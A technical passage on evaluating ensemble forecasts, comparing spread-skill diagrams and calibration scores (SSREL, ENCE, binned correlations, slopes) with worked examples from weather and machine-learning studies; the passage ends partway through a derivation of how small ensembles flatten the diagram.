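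Sorting the forecasts by the true value is a subtler mistake. Suppose the temperature at some place averages 15 degrees, the ensemble mean varies around this with a standard deviation of 4, and the truth varies around the ensemble mean with a standard deviation of 3. The ensemble is large and reliable, with a spread of 3 every day. Observed temperatures then have a standard deviation of 5. On days when the temperature is exactly 25 degrees, the truth is usually above the ensemble mean, by 3.6 degrees on average, and the RMSE is 4.33. On days when it is exactly 15 degrees, the RMSE is only 2.40. The ensemble therefore seems overconfident about hot days and underconfident about ordinary ones, even though it is reliable.

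Statisticians know this effect from evaluating forecasts of extreme events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that judging forecasts only on cases where an extreme event occurred can discredit even the best forecasts, whereas grouping cases by the forecast does not cause this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that judging forecasts this way rewards forecasters who exaggerate, because it ignores their false alarms.

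Yang and Yee's procedure nevertheless sorts the test cases by true value. They trained ensembles of 2 to 16 networks to predict the aerodynamic forces on a missile, and divided 980 test cases into 20 bins. The distortion is probably slight in their study, because the true values came from a simulation without random noise. If the networks' errors are also small compared with the range of those values, sorting by true value is almost the same as sorting by predicted value. But cases with large and small spread still end up in the same bins, so the plot is a weak test of whether error grows with spread. With noisy data, the procedure would also produce a larger distortion.

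### Yes-or-no outcomes

Haynes and colleagues also use the diagram for classification, where the model predicts the probability of an event. Each ensemble member is a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so spread and RMSE are both in units of probability. They tried this on forecasts of thunderstorms an hour ahead over Taiwan, with bins 0.01 wide. A network with Monte Carlo dropout was overconfident in every bin. A second network, trained to predict percentiles, was close to the diagonal for spreads up to 0.06, which covered 77 percent of cases, and underconfident at larger spreads.

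The diagonal is a questionable target when members forecast the probability of a yes-or-no event. Suppose all 100 members give a 30 percent chance of a storm, and storms follow 30 percent of the time. The forecast probability is exactly right, yet the spread is 0 and the RMSE is 0.46, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. With the same mean forecast, the spread could reach 0.46 only if 30 members gave a probability of 1 and the other 70 gave 0. A point above the diagonal therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. Haynes and colleagues describe a separate plot for checking the probabilities, which shows predicted probability against how often the event occurred.

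## How is the diagram reduced to a single score?

An analyst comparing dozens of ensembles needs a single number for each diagram. Several such numbers exist, and their names are easy to confuse. "Spread-skill reliability" is the most confusing because writers use it loosely. Haynes and colleagues use it for a distance, which they abbreviate to SSREL, while *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* uses a similar term when discussing correlation. The Glossary of Meteorology has a clearer name for the correlation in its entry *Spread skill correlation*.

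Machine-learning papers add to the confusion. *AtmoRep* (2023), on a neural network trained on atmospheric data, describes the spread-skill ratio as "a measure of the correlation" between spread and error. But the paper computes overall spread divided by overall error, which can equal 1 even when the two are uncorrelated. *DEF* (2025), on making weather ensembles with a diffusion model, treats spread proportional to the error as a sign of reliability, but an ensemble with half the spread it needs in every case would also meet that condition.

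Checking the formula is therefore safer than trusting the name. The ideal value also helps identify the score, since it is 0 for a distance and 1 for a ratio, slope or correlation. If errors are typically about 1 degree, a score of 0.9 is good for a ratio but very poor for an SSREL in degrees.

### The average distance from the diagonal

With $K$ bins, $N_k$ cases in bin $k$ and $N$ cases in all, Haynes and colleagues define

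$$\mathrm{SSREL}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{RMSE}_k-\mathrm{SD}_k\right|$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_k$ and $\mathrm{RMSE}_k$ are the horizontal and vertical positions of the bin's point. If 900 cases fall in a bin whose point is 0.1 degrees above the diagonal, and 100 in a bin whose point is 2 degrees below it, SSREL is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 degrees. Gaps above and below the diagonal add up, whereas in the spread-skill ratio they can cancel.

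Crowded bins dominate the score because of the bin weights. In *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate the part of a climate model that handles gravity waves. These are ripples in the air, too small for the model's grid, that slow down or speed up the wind. The team made 1,000-member ensembles in three ways: with a Bayesian network, whose weights are random draws from a learned distribution; with dropout; and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses the inputs to a few random numbers before predicting.

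| Source of the waves | Method | SSREL (× 0.0001) | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | Bayesian network | 1.29 | 0.73 |
| Storms | Dropout | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| Storms | Autoencoder | 2.14 | 0.72 |
| Weather fronts | Bayesian network | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Weather fronts | Dropout | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| Weather fronts | Autoencoder | 5.21 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian network has the best SSREL for both sources, and dropout has the best ratio. Sun and colleagues explain that most cases lie in the first bin, where spread and error are both tiny, so SSREL mainly reflects that bin. The ratio depends more on the rare cases with large values. For fronts, the Bayesian network and the autoencoder have the same ratio, but the autoencoder's SSREL is more than four times as large. The team also reports an R-squared for each method, which measures the accuracy of the ensemble mean and doesn't depend on spread.

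Cases with large spread hardly affect the ratio either if they are rare enough. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.04 for forecasts of an area around Fontainebleau, although the spread was too large in the high-spread bins. A user who cares most about those cases would learn little from the overall score.

SSREL and the ratio also disagreed in a test on synthetic data by Haynes and colleagues. A network that predicts a normal distribution had the best SSREL, 0.079, while a network with several outputs had the best ratio, 0.79. Three of the four networks had an SSREL below 0.12, yet none had a ratio above 0.8. Points so close to the diagonal should give a ratio nearer to 1.

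Most of this discrepancy arises because they divide the plain average of the standard deviations by the RMSE, which, as explained earlier, makes the ratio too low. For the network with the best SSREL, the average spread was 23 percent below the RMSE. The RMSE fell below 1.0 only after they discarded the most uncertain cases, so for all cases together it was evidently above 1.0, and the shortfall was more than 0.23. The distances of the points from the diagonal can explain at most 0.079 of that shortfall.

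SSREL has the units of the predicted quantity. An SSREL of 0.6 degrees Celsius is 1.08 degrees Fahrenheit, and it can't be meaningfully compared with an SSREL for rainfall in millimetres. The tiny values in the gravity-wave study don't by themselves show good reliability, because the drag that those networks predict is also tiny.

The score also depends on accuracy. If a better model halved every error and every spread, the ensemble would be just as overconfident, but its SSREL would be half as large. Dividing SSREL by the overall RMSE removes this effect along with the units.

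The formula also doesn't correct for ensemble size. A reliable ensemble of ten members has an expected RMSE about 5 percent above its spread, so with an average spread of 1.5 degrees its SSREL would be about 0.07 even with unlimited data. Walt and colleagues avoid this in their diagrams by subtracting the variance divided by $M$ from the squared errors in each bin.

### Relative distances

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) expresses each gap as a fraction of the spread. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* defines it as

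$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\left|\mathrm{RMSE}_k-\mathrm{RMV}_k\right|}{\mathrm{RMV}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{RMV}_k$, the root of the mean variance, is the root-mean-square spread in the bin. The bins hold equal numbers of cases, so they need no weights. ENCE has no units, and analysts often give it as a percentage.

The paper introduced the score because an earlier test was too easy to pass. That test pools all cases and checks whether 60 percent of outcomes fall within the 60 percent intervals, 90 percent within the 90 percent intervals, and so on. The paper constructs an example in which the width of each predicted distribution is random and unrelated to the case, yet the intervals at every level contain exactly the right share of outcomes. Grouping cases by predicted uncertainty exposes this fault, because cases with small and large random widths have the same typical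 error.

Because ENCE divides by the spread, it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the spread is ten times too small in every bin, ENCE is 9, but if it is ten times too large, ENCE is only 0.9. Overdispersion alone cannot push the score above 1, but a single bin with very small spread can dominate the average.

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) keeps the weights of SSREL but compares variances. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) gives it as

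$$\mathrm{UCE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{MSE}_k-\mathrm{MV}_k\right|$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_k$ is the mean squared error in the bin and $\mathrm{MV}_k$ the mean variance. Its units are squared, and it gives more weight to bins with large spread. If the RMSE exceeds the spread by 0.1 degrees, the bin's gap is 0.21 square degrees at a spread of 1 degree and 2.01 at a spread of 10.

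ENCE remains in use. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals from optical sensors, computed it with 15 bins. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) examines it along with other measures.

### The correlation across bins

Hopson, Weiss and Webster (2007), in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, proposed averaging the errors in each spread bin and then correlating the averages with the spread. With $\overline{\mathrm{SD}}$ and $\overline{\mathrm{RMSE}}$ for the averages over the bins, and RMSE as the measure of error, the binned correlation is

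$$r=\frac{\sum_k(\mathrm{SD}_k-\overline{\mathrm{SD}})(\mathrm{RMSE}_k-\overline{\mathrm{RMSE}})}{\sqrt{\sum_k(\mathrm{SD}_k-\overline{\mathrm{SD}})^2\;\sum_k(\mathrm{RMSE}_k-\overline{\mathrm{RMSE}})^2}}$$

Scher and Messori instead correlate the spread and error of single forecasts. That correlation stays well below 1 even for a perfect ensemble, so Hopson and colleagues looked for an alternative.

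They tested the binned version on ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river catchment, one to ten days ahead. To simulate a perfect ensemble, they picked one member at random and treated it as the truth. To simulate an ensemble with no skill, they paired each forecast with a randomly chosen observation. They estimated the range of correlations that each simulated ensemble could produce, allowing for limited data and errors in the observations.

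The perfect ensemble's correlations clustered near 1 at every lead time, while those of the ensemble with no skill were scattered over a broad range. The range for the real forecasts overlapped both, so the score could not show whether their spread was informative.

Hopson and colleagues also tried a simple statistical model in which the likely error depends only on the amount of rain forecast. It scored slightly better than the ensemble at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. The model is a more demanding comparison than an ensemble with no skill, because heavy rain is harder to predict than light rain and an ensemble's spread could reflect little more than that.

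### The slope

Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, fit a straight line through the points and use its slope as the score. They study forecasts two to six weeks ahead, where useful predictions depend on occasional periods of unusually low uncertainty. They want to know whether the error is smaller when the spread is smaller.

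They sort the cases by ensemble variance, divide them into ten bins with equal numbers of cases, and average the variance and the squared error in each. To correct for ensemble size, they multiply the squared error by $M/(M+1)$. Writing $V_k$ for the average variance in a bin and $E_k$ for the corrected squared error, the spread-reliability slope (SRS) is

$$\mathrm{SRS}=\frac{\sum_k (V_k-\overline{V})(E_k-\overline{E})}{\sum_k (V_k-\overline{V})^2}$$

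A slope of 1 means that when variance differs between bins, squared error differs by the same amount. A slope below 1 means the spread varies too much, and a slope above 1 means it varies too little, as on the diagram. Rupp and colleagues warn that with too few cases, the slope can exceed 1 or be negative by chance, even when the ensemble is sound.

Slopes measured on different axes aren't directly comparable. An ensemble whose errors are always twice its spread has a slope of 2 on a plot of RMSE against standard deviation, but its SRS is 4 because SRS uses the squares of both quantities.

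### Four ensembles compared

Four hypothetical large ensembles, A to D, illustrate how the scores differ. Each has five bins with equal numbers of cases. In A, B and C, every case in the first bin has a spread of 0.5 degrees, and the spreads in the other bins are 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 degrees. In D, every case has a spread of 1.5 degrees. The ratio uses the root-mean-square spread.

| Ensemble | Error in the five bins | SSREL | ENCE | Binned correlation | SRS | Spread-skill ratio |
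|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: error equals spread | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: error is double the spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| C: error is the same in every bin | 1.5 in each | 0.6 | 0.63 | undefined | 0 | 1.11 |
| D: spread and error are both constant | 1.5 in each | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 1 |

The correlation does not depend on scale, so A and B both score 1 although B has only half the spread it needs. An offset also has little effect on it. If A's forecasts had a constant bias of 1 degree, its errors would rise to between 1.12 and 2.69 degrees, but the correlation would fall only to 0.997.

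The correlation also does not depend on how steeply the error rises. In C it is undefined, because the error does not vary. If C's errors instead rose in equal steps from 1.48 degrees in the first bin to 1.52 in the last, the correlation would be exactly 1. The spread would still be practically useless, with an SSREL of 0.59 and a slope of 0.02.

SSREL and ENCE have the opposite weakness, because an ensemble with constant spread can get a perfect score. D scores 0 on both, the same as A, although its spread is the same every day and could be replaced by the RMSE of past forecasts. D could be the best possible ensemble only if all cases really are equally uncertain.

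Both distances also rank C above B, so a developer who chose between them by SSREL alone would discard B. But B is the more useful ensemble, because it orders its cases perfectly and its spread only needs to be doubled, while no rescaling would make C's spread informative.

The slope distinguishes A, B and C, but an offset does not change it. With a constant bias of 1 degree, A would keep a slope of 1 while its ratio fell to 0.86. However, the ratio is close to 1 for C, because the bins with too much spread compensate for those with too little.

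The slope and the ratio together show whether the fitted line lies on the diagonal. The line always passes through the point given by the average variance and the average squared error. If the ratio is 1 after the correction for ensemble size, that point is on the diagonal, and if the slope is also 1, the whole line is on it. The points could still curve around the line, which SSREL would detect.

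Some researchers have tried to combine the properties in one number. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) divides 1 by the coefficient of variation of the spreads, $C_v$, adds the result to ENCE and takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{LENCE}=\log\left|\mathrm{ENCE}+\frac{1}{C_v}\right|$$

Lower scores are better, and D now gets the worst possible score because its $C_v$ of zero makes the second term infinite. But more variation in the spread improves the score even if the variation is uninformative. A, B and C all have a $C_v$ of 0.47 and score 0.75, 1.14 and 1.01 with natural logarithms, so C still ranks above B. D would get an infinite score even in a place where every day really was equally uncertain. Reporting ENCE and $C_v$ separately avoids this problem.

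### Noise makes distances larger

The values in the table assume unlimited data. With a finite number of cases, the RMSE in each bin is a little too high or too low by chance, and the absolute value turns both into a positive gap. The average gap is therefore above zero even for a perfect ensemble.

We can estimate its size for a large, reliable ensemble with independent, normally distributed errors. The RMSE of $n$ cases varies by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, as noted earlier. The average absolute value of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives an expected gap of $s_k/\sqrt{\pi n}$ in a bin with spread $s_k$. With $N$ cases in $K$ equal bins, $n = N/K$, so

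$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SSREL}]\approx\bar{s}\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{\pi N}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average spread. For ensemble A with 1,000 cases, this gives 0.06 degrees with 5 bins, 0.12 with 20 and 0.24 with 80. A careless comparison could take these for three ensembles of different quality.

*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) reports the same effect in ENCE, which grows with the square root of the number of bins when the uncertainties are right. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and perfect uncertainties, 36 bins gave an ENCE of 5 percent. When the uncertainties were clearly wrong, ENCE depended much less on the number of bins, because most of the gaps had the same sign and the noise averaged out. The noise therefore matters most when comparing good ensembles with one another.

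Pernot's remedy is to compute ENCE with several numbers of bins, plot it against the square root of the number of bins, and extend a fitted straight line back to zero bins. If the uncertainties are right, the ENCE at that point should be zero, within the line's margin of error. For 13,885 predicted molecular energies, other researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5 percent with 15 bins. Pernot's line gave 1.9 percent at zero bins, so much of the reported value was noise, but a small real error remained. For two sets of materials data whose uncertainties had already been recalibrated, the lines gave 6 and 7 percent.

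A few extreme errors can distort the fit. The molecular data included several at high uncertainty, which together inflated one bin. When there were few bins, that bin made up a large share of the average, so Pernot left those values out. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) recommends at least 30 cases in every bin and notes that ENCE has no threshold below which an ensemble passes.

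The procedure that Hopson and colleagues used for the correlation could also provide a benchmark for SSREL. The analyst removes one random member from each case, treats it as the truth, and computes SSREL from the remaining members with the same number of bins. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that a reliable ensemble of nearly the same size would get with the same number of cases. For weather maps, the analyst should remove the same member across the whole map, so that errors at neighbouring places stay related. An SSREL inside the range is not evidence that the ensemble is unreliable.

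### A high correlation from few bins is weak evidence

With five bins, a correlation $r$ of 0.8 can easily arise by chance. If the five errors are independent draws from one normal distribution, unrelated to spread, $r$ exceeds 0.8 about one time in twenty. An analyst who checks twenty variables with uninformative spread should expect about one such result.

Collecting more cases without adding bins does not solve this problem. The five errors move closer together, but $r$ ignores scale, so the remaining differences produce a high correlation by chance just as often. Using more bins helps, provided that each bin still has enough cases for a real relationship to show through the noise. With ten bins, $r$ exceeds 0.8 by chance only about one time in 370.

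Averaging within the bins removes most of the scatter between single cases, so with enough data, even a weak relationship between spread and error can produce a binned correlation close to 1. The binned correlation therefore does not measure how closely spread follows error in a single forecast.

R-squared is a worse score than the correlation because squaring hides the sign. An ensemble whose errors shrink as its spread grows could have a correlation of −0.9 and an R-squared of 0.81. Even when spread and error are unrelated, five points will give an R-squared above 0.64 about one time in ten.

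## How closely can spread follow error from case to case?

Even in a perfect ensemble, spread follows error only loosely from case to case. Spread predicts the typical size of an error, but the error in any one case is a single random draw, which may be large or close to zero.

In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, the best ensemble has a spread of 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on stormy ones. If its errors follow a normal distribution, a stormy-day forecast will still be more accurate than a calm-day forecast about one time in five. Changing the spread could not prevent this, because the spread is already exactly right.

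The correlation between each case's spread and the size of its single error therefore has an upper limit, which depends on how much the spread varies from case to case.

### Deriving the ceiling

Take a large, reliable ensemble whose errors are normally distributed. In a case with spread $s$, the error of the ensemble mean is $e = sz$, where $z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, so the expected absolute error is 0.80 times the spread. Over many cases this gives

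$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,|e|)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mathrm{Var}(s),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(|e|)=\mathbb{E}[s^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[s]^2$$

The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of $s$ and $|e|$. It takes a simple form if we define

$$g=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which Hopson and colleagues call the governing ratio. It equals 1 if the spread never changes and falls towards 0 as the spread becomes more variable. The ceiling is then

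$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1-g}{1-2g/\pi}}$$

If the spread typically varies by 30 percent around its average, meaning that the standard deviation of the spreads is 0.3 times their mean, $g$ is 1/1.09, or 0.92, and the ceiling is 0.36. Other amounts of variation give:

| Variation in spread | $g$ | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 30 percent | 0.92 | 0.36 |
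| 50 percent | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 100 percent | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.80 |

The calm and stormy days are the 50 percent case. A perfect ensemble for that place would have a correlation of 0.51 between spread and absolute error, so its spread would account for only about a quarter of the variance in the absolute errors.

The ceiling is different for variance and squared error. If we define $g$ with the variance $s^2$ in place of $s$, and use the fact that the average of $z^4$ is 3, the same steps lead to

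$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{1-g}{3-g}}$$

This correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. For the calm and stormy days, the same perfect ensemble has a correlation of 0.51 under the other definition and 0.40 under this one. Jewson, in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, lists four definitions in common use, including two that pair a squared quantity with an unsquared one. Published correlations are comparable only if they use the same definition.

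### How forecasters came to expect less

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several groups correlated spread with error and were disappointed. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, list more than a dozen such studies, on subjects from tropical cyclone tracks to rainstorms. The points were usually widely scattered, and the correlations were generally no higher than 0.6 to 0.7.

Houtekamer (1993) showed that a perfect ensemble would have the same problem. In his random model, the logarithm of the spread follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\beta$. Then $g$ equals $e^{-\beta^2}$, and the correlation between spread and error approaches 0.80 only as $\beta$ grows without limit. Grimit and Mass put $\beta$ at 0.3 to 0.5 for real ensembles, so the highest possible correlation is between 0.36 and 0.53.

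By similar reasoning, Whitaker and Loughe predicted that the correlation should be higher in places where the spread varies more from day to day, and that the spread should be most useful when it is unusually large or small. In operational forecasts from the American National Centers for Environmental Prediction, they found that regional differences in the spread-skill relationship were related to regional differences in how much the spread varied. Two winters of forecasts were too few to study the causes, so, as NOAA recounts, researchers ran a simplified model of the atmosphere for 21 winters. In the model's three-day forecasts, spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the large-scale circulation alter the jet streams.

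The ceiling on the correlation between spread and error also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. According to NOAA's *Experimental week 2 forecasts of extreme events using the operational NCEP ensemble*, spread comes close to its long-term average by the second week and no longer varies much between cases. The correlation must then be near zero, even if the spread is the right size.

An analyst can raise the highest possible correlation between spread and error without improving the ensemble. If the spreads are normally distributed with a standard deviation that is 30 percent of their mean, keeping only the cases in the highest and lowest tenths raises this limit from 0.36 to 0.53. Combining errors from many places also raises it, because the RMSE over a map averages many random draws. With the same variation in spread, ten independent locations that share the same spread in each case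 raise the limit to 0.79. A correlation computed from whole maps may therefore be much higher than one from a single weather station for the same ensemble.

### The Brahmaputra test

Hopson and colleagues compared spread-error correlations in real forecasts with the values a perfect ensemble would reach. To represent a perfect ensemble, they again treated a randomly chosen member as the truth. The forecasts were the same Brahmaputra rainfall forecasts, from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, that they used to test the binned correlation. *Forecasting severe floods of the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers* (Hopson, Webster and colleagues, 2008) describes the system these forecasts fed, which warns Bangladesh of floods up to ten days ahead.

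| Probable lead time | Actual correlation | Perfect ensemble | Actual divided by perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 4 days | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 7 days | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 10 days | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The lead times are inferred. Hopson and colleagues report that $g$ rises with lead time. A higher $g$ means a lower ceiling, so the highest value for a perfect ensemble should be the one for one-day forecasts.

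The actual correlations are nearly the same at one day and at ten, but the one-day forecasts reached only half of the highest possible correlation, while the ten-day forecasts reached almost three quarters. The spread of the one-day forecasts varied a great deal, and much of that variation did not correspond to larger or smaller errors. By day ten the spread was a more reliable indicator of error, but it varied less from case to case, which lowered the highest possible correlation.

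Part of the shortfall comes from errors in the rainfall measurements, which combined satellite estimates with rain gauges. These errors lower the actual correlation but not the perfect ensemble's, because its "truth" is a forecast. The effect is probably largest at one day.

### Dividing by the ceiling

*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* argues that the correlation's worst defect is that it depends on the stability of the physical system as well as the quality of the ensemble. A good ensemble will have a low correlation in a place where every day is about equally hard to forecast. The paper recommends asking separately whether the spread varies enough to make an ensemble worth running, and whether the expected error varies with the spread. The ratio $g$ answers the first question. For the second, the paper uses the normalised correlation, which compares the correlation with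 its theoretical limit, as in the last column of the table above.

A little algebra shows what the division achieves. Let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation of the error in each case, which nobody can observe, and let the ensemble's spread $s$ be imperfect. If the errors are still normal and unbiased, the correlation is a product:

$$\mathrm{corr}(s,|e|)=\mathrm{corr}(s,\sigma)\times r_{\max}(\sigma)$$

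The first factor measures how well the spread follows the true uncertainty. The second is the ceiling, computed from the variation in $\sigma$. A low correlation can come from either factor, so by itself it is not evidence that the ensemble is bad. In either case, though, the spread is a poor guide to the size of individual errors.

Dividing by the ceiling would isolate the first factor if we knew how much $\sigma$ varies. In practice analysts compute the ceiling from the ensemble's own spread, which may vary too much or too little. Consider two ensembles whose spread varies by 30 percent:

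- In one, the true uncertainty also varies by 30 percent, but its correlation with the spread is only 0.5. The case-by-case correlation is 0.18.
- In the other, the spread follows the true uncertainty perfectly, but the uncertainty varies by only 15 percent. The case-by-case correlation is 0.19.

Dividing by 0.36 gives about 0.5 for both, although the second ensemble ranks every case correctly and the first doesn't. A line fitted to a plot of typical error against spread would have a slope of one half for both, so the slope would not distinguish them either. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* describes the same difficulty with real forecasts. After calibration, the predictable variation in the spread was only a small fraction of the average spread. The original spread might have followed the uncertainty but varied too much, or varied by the right amount but followed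 the uncertainty poorly. The paper suggests the second explanation but could not confirm it.

The normalised correlation can exceed 1. If the true uncertainty varies by 30 percent and the spread follows it perfectly but varies by only 15 percent, the correlation is 0.36 and the apparent ceiling is 0.19.

The formula also assumes normal errors and a large ensemble. Spaeth and Roberts (2026) explain in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* that the spread of a finite ensemble is a noisy estimate of the true spread, and that this noise lowers the correlation further. Treating one member as the truth, as in the Brahmaputra test, is safer because the benchmark then has nearly the same noise as the real ensemble and the same non-normal distribution of rainfall.

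### What a high correlation leaves open

*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) cites Hopson's work for the view that a strong correlation indicates that an ensemble can reliably estimate its uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because the correlation does not depend on the scale of the spread. Doubling every spread changes neither the correlation nor its normalised form, $g$.

*DEF* makes a different mistake by inferring from the correlation that maximizing an ensemble's spread leads to a larger error. Moving the members further from an unchanged mean increases the spread but doesn't change the error of the mean.

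Jewson raises a subtler objection, that the correlation may be large even when the spread adds almost nothing useful. Suppose the uncertainty varies only between 2.9 and 3.1 degrees, and the spread predicts these variations. A forecaster could assume 3 degrees every day without losing anything noticeable. With normal errors, however, the ceiling on the correlation for single cases is only about 0.05 when the uncertainty varies this little. The objection applies much more strongly to the normalised correlation, which would be 1.

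Jewson prefers to measure what the spread contributes to the final forecast after calibration. One measure compares the variation in the spread with the variation in the expected temperature. In a year of ECMWF forecasts for London Heathrow, the expected temperature changed far more from day to day than the uncertainty did at every lead time. Another measure is how much the spread improves the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to what happened. By this measure, Jewson found that the spread added little to temperature forecasts, but concedes that it might matter more to someone interested mainly in extreme temperatures.

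### Competing with a simpler predictor

Hopson and colleagues turn the normalised correlation into a skill score by adding a reference forecast:

$$SS_r=\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}-r_{\text{reference}}}{r_{\text{perfect}}-r_{\text{reference}}}\times 100\%$$

If the reference assumes the same uncertainty every day, its correlation is zero and the score is the actual correlation divided by the perfect one. The score can fall sharply against a better reference. The four-day Brahmaputra forecasts score 73 percent against a reference with zero correlation, but would score 6 percent against a hypothetical reference with a correlation of 0.40.

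Hopson and colleagues compared the ensemble's spread with such a alternative, a statistical model that predicts the error from the amount of rain forecast. The model did better in the case-by-case comparison, so the spread's skill score was negative. The ensemble mean was still needed to supply the rain forecast, but the day-to-day changes in spread gave no advantage over a formula that takes almost no computation. They conclude that outperforming a model of this kind is the truer test of whether varying spread is useful.

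### Predicting the distribution of the error

Grimit and Mass object to the correlation because it treats uncertainty and error as the same thing. They instead use the spread to predict the whole distribution of possible errors. The forecaster collects past cases with spread similar to today's and uses their errors as the predicted distribution.

Grouping removes most of the scatter, as it does with the binned correlation. In *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues simulated 100,000 forecasts with 20 members each and sorted them by ensemble variance into groups of 1,000. The R-squared between ensemble variance and error variance across the groups was at least 0.92 in all six experiments, including two in which the ensemble's variance was three times too large or too small. For the variances in their basic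 experiment, the formula above gives a maximum case-by-case correlation of 0.33, or an R-squared of 0.11.

Grimit and Mass tested their approach on 10,000 simulated forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with a $\beta$ of 0.5. They scored the predicted error distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole distribution with the outcome. The baseline used all past errors, regardless of spread. Grouping by ensemble variance improved the score by 3 percent over the baseline, and using each ensemble's distribution directly improved it by 6 percent. Most of the gain came from cases with very large or very small spread, as Whitaker and Loughe had predicted. These gains are small even though the ensemble's only fault was its finite size, and they suggest how much a user can expect to gain from varying spread on an average day.

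The best measure of spread depends on what the user needs. Grimit and Mass also divided the possible outcomes into ten equally likely categories and predicted whether the forecast would fall in the correct one. Grouping by variance improved on the baseline by only 2.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for grouping by the share of members in the most common category. The full ensemble distribution again did best, with a 16 percent improvement.

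Van Schaeybroeck (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, also argues for predicting a distribution, and offers a way to test the spread without bins. Errors scatter more widely when the spread is large, which violates an assumption of ordinary linear regression. Taking logarithms turns the product $|e| = s|z|$ into a sum:

$$\log|e|=\log s+\log|z|$$

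The scatter is now the same at every spread, and for a large, perfect ensemble the fitted line should have a slope of 1. The test still needs many cases because, with normal errors, the random term $\log|z|$ has a standard deviation of 1.11 in natural logarithms, more than twice the typical variation in $\log s$. In this test, the relationship between spread and error high in the atmosphere in ECMWF's ensemble over Europe was consistent with a perfectly reliable system at intermediate lead times.

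## How do small ensembles and pooled data distort the diagram?

An ensemble's spread is an estimate calculated from a limited number of members. If the true standard deviation of tomorrow's temperature is 2 degrees, ten members drawn from a normal distribution will usually have a spread between about 1.5 and 2.4 degrees. By chance alone, the spread typically varies by 23 percent with ten members, 10 percent with fifty and 7 percent with a hundred.

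The diagram sorts cases by this noisy estimate, so chance partly determines which bin a case ends up in. The bins on the right contain truly uncertain cases, but also ordinary cases whose members happened to scatter widely. The errors in those ordinary cases are no larger than usual, so they pull the bin's RMSE below its spread. On the left, cases whose members happened to agree push the RMSE above the spread. The curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal even if the ensemble is reliable. Collecting more cases makes the RMSE in each bin more precise, but sampling noise still puts some cases in the wrong bins.

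### How much the curve flattens

Let $v$ be the true variance in a case and $s^2$ the ensemble variance. With $M$ independent, normally distributed members, $s^2$ equals $v$ on average and varies around it with a variance of $2v^2/(M-1)$. Over many cases, the variation in $s^2$ is the real variation plus this noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2)=\mathrm{Var}(v)+\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{M-1}$$

Now take the squared error of the ensemble mean, corrected for ensemble size, and call it $E$. Its expected value in each case is $v$. The noise in $s^2$ is unrelated to the error, so the covariance of $s^2$ and $E$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(v)$. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance divided by the variance of the quantity on the horizontal axis, which gives

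$$\text{expected slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\dfrac{2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{M-1}}$$

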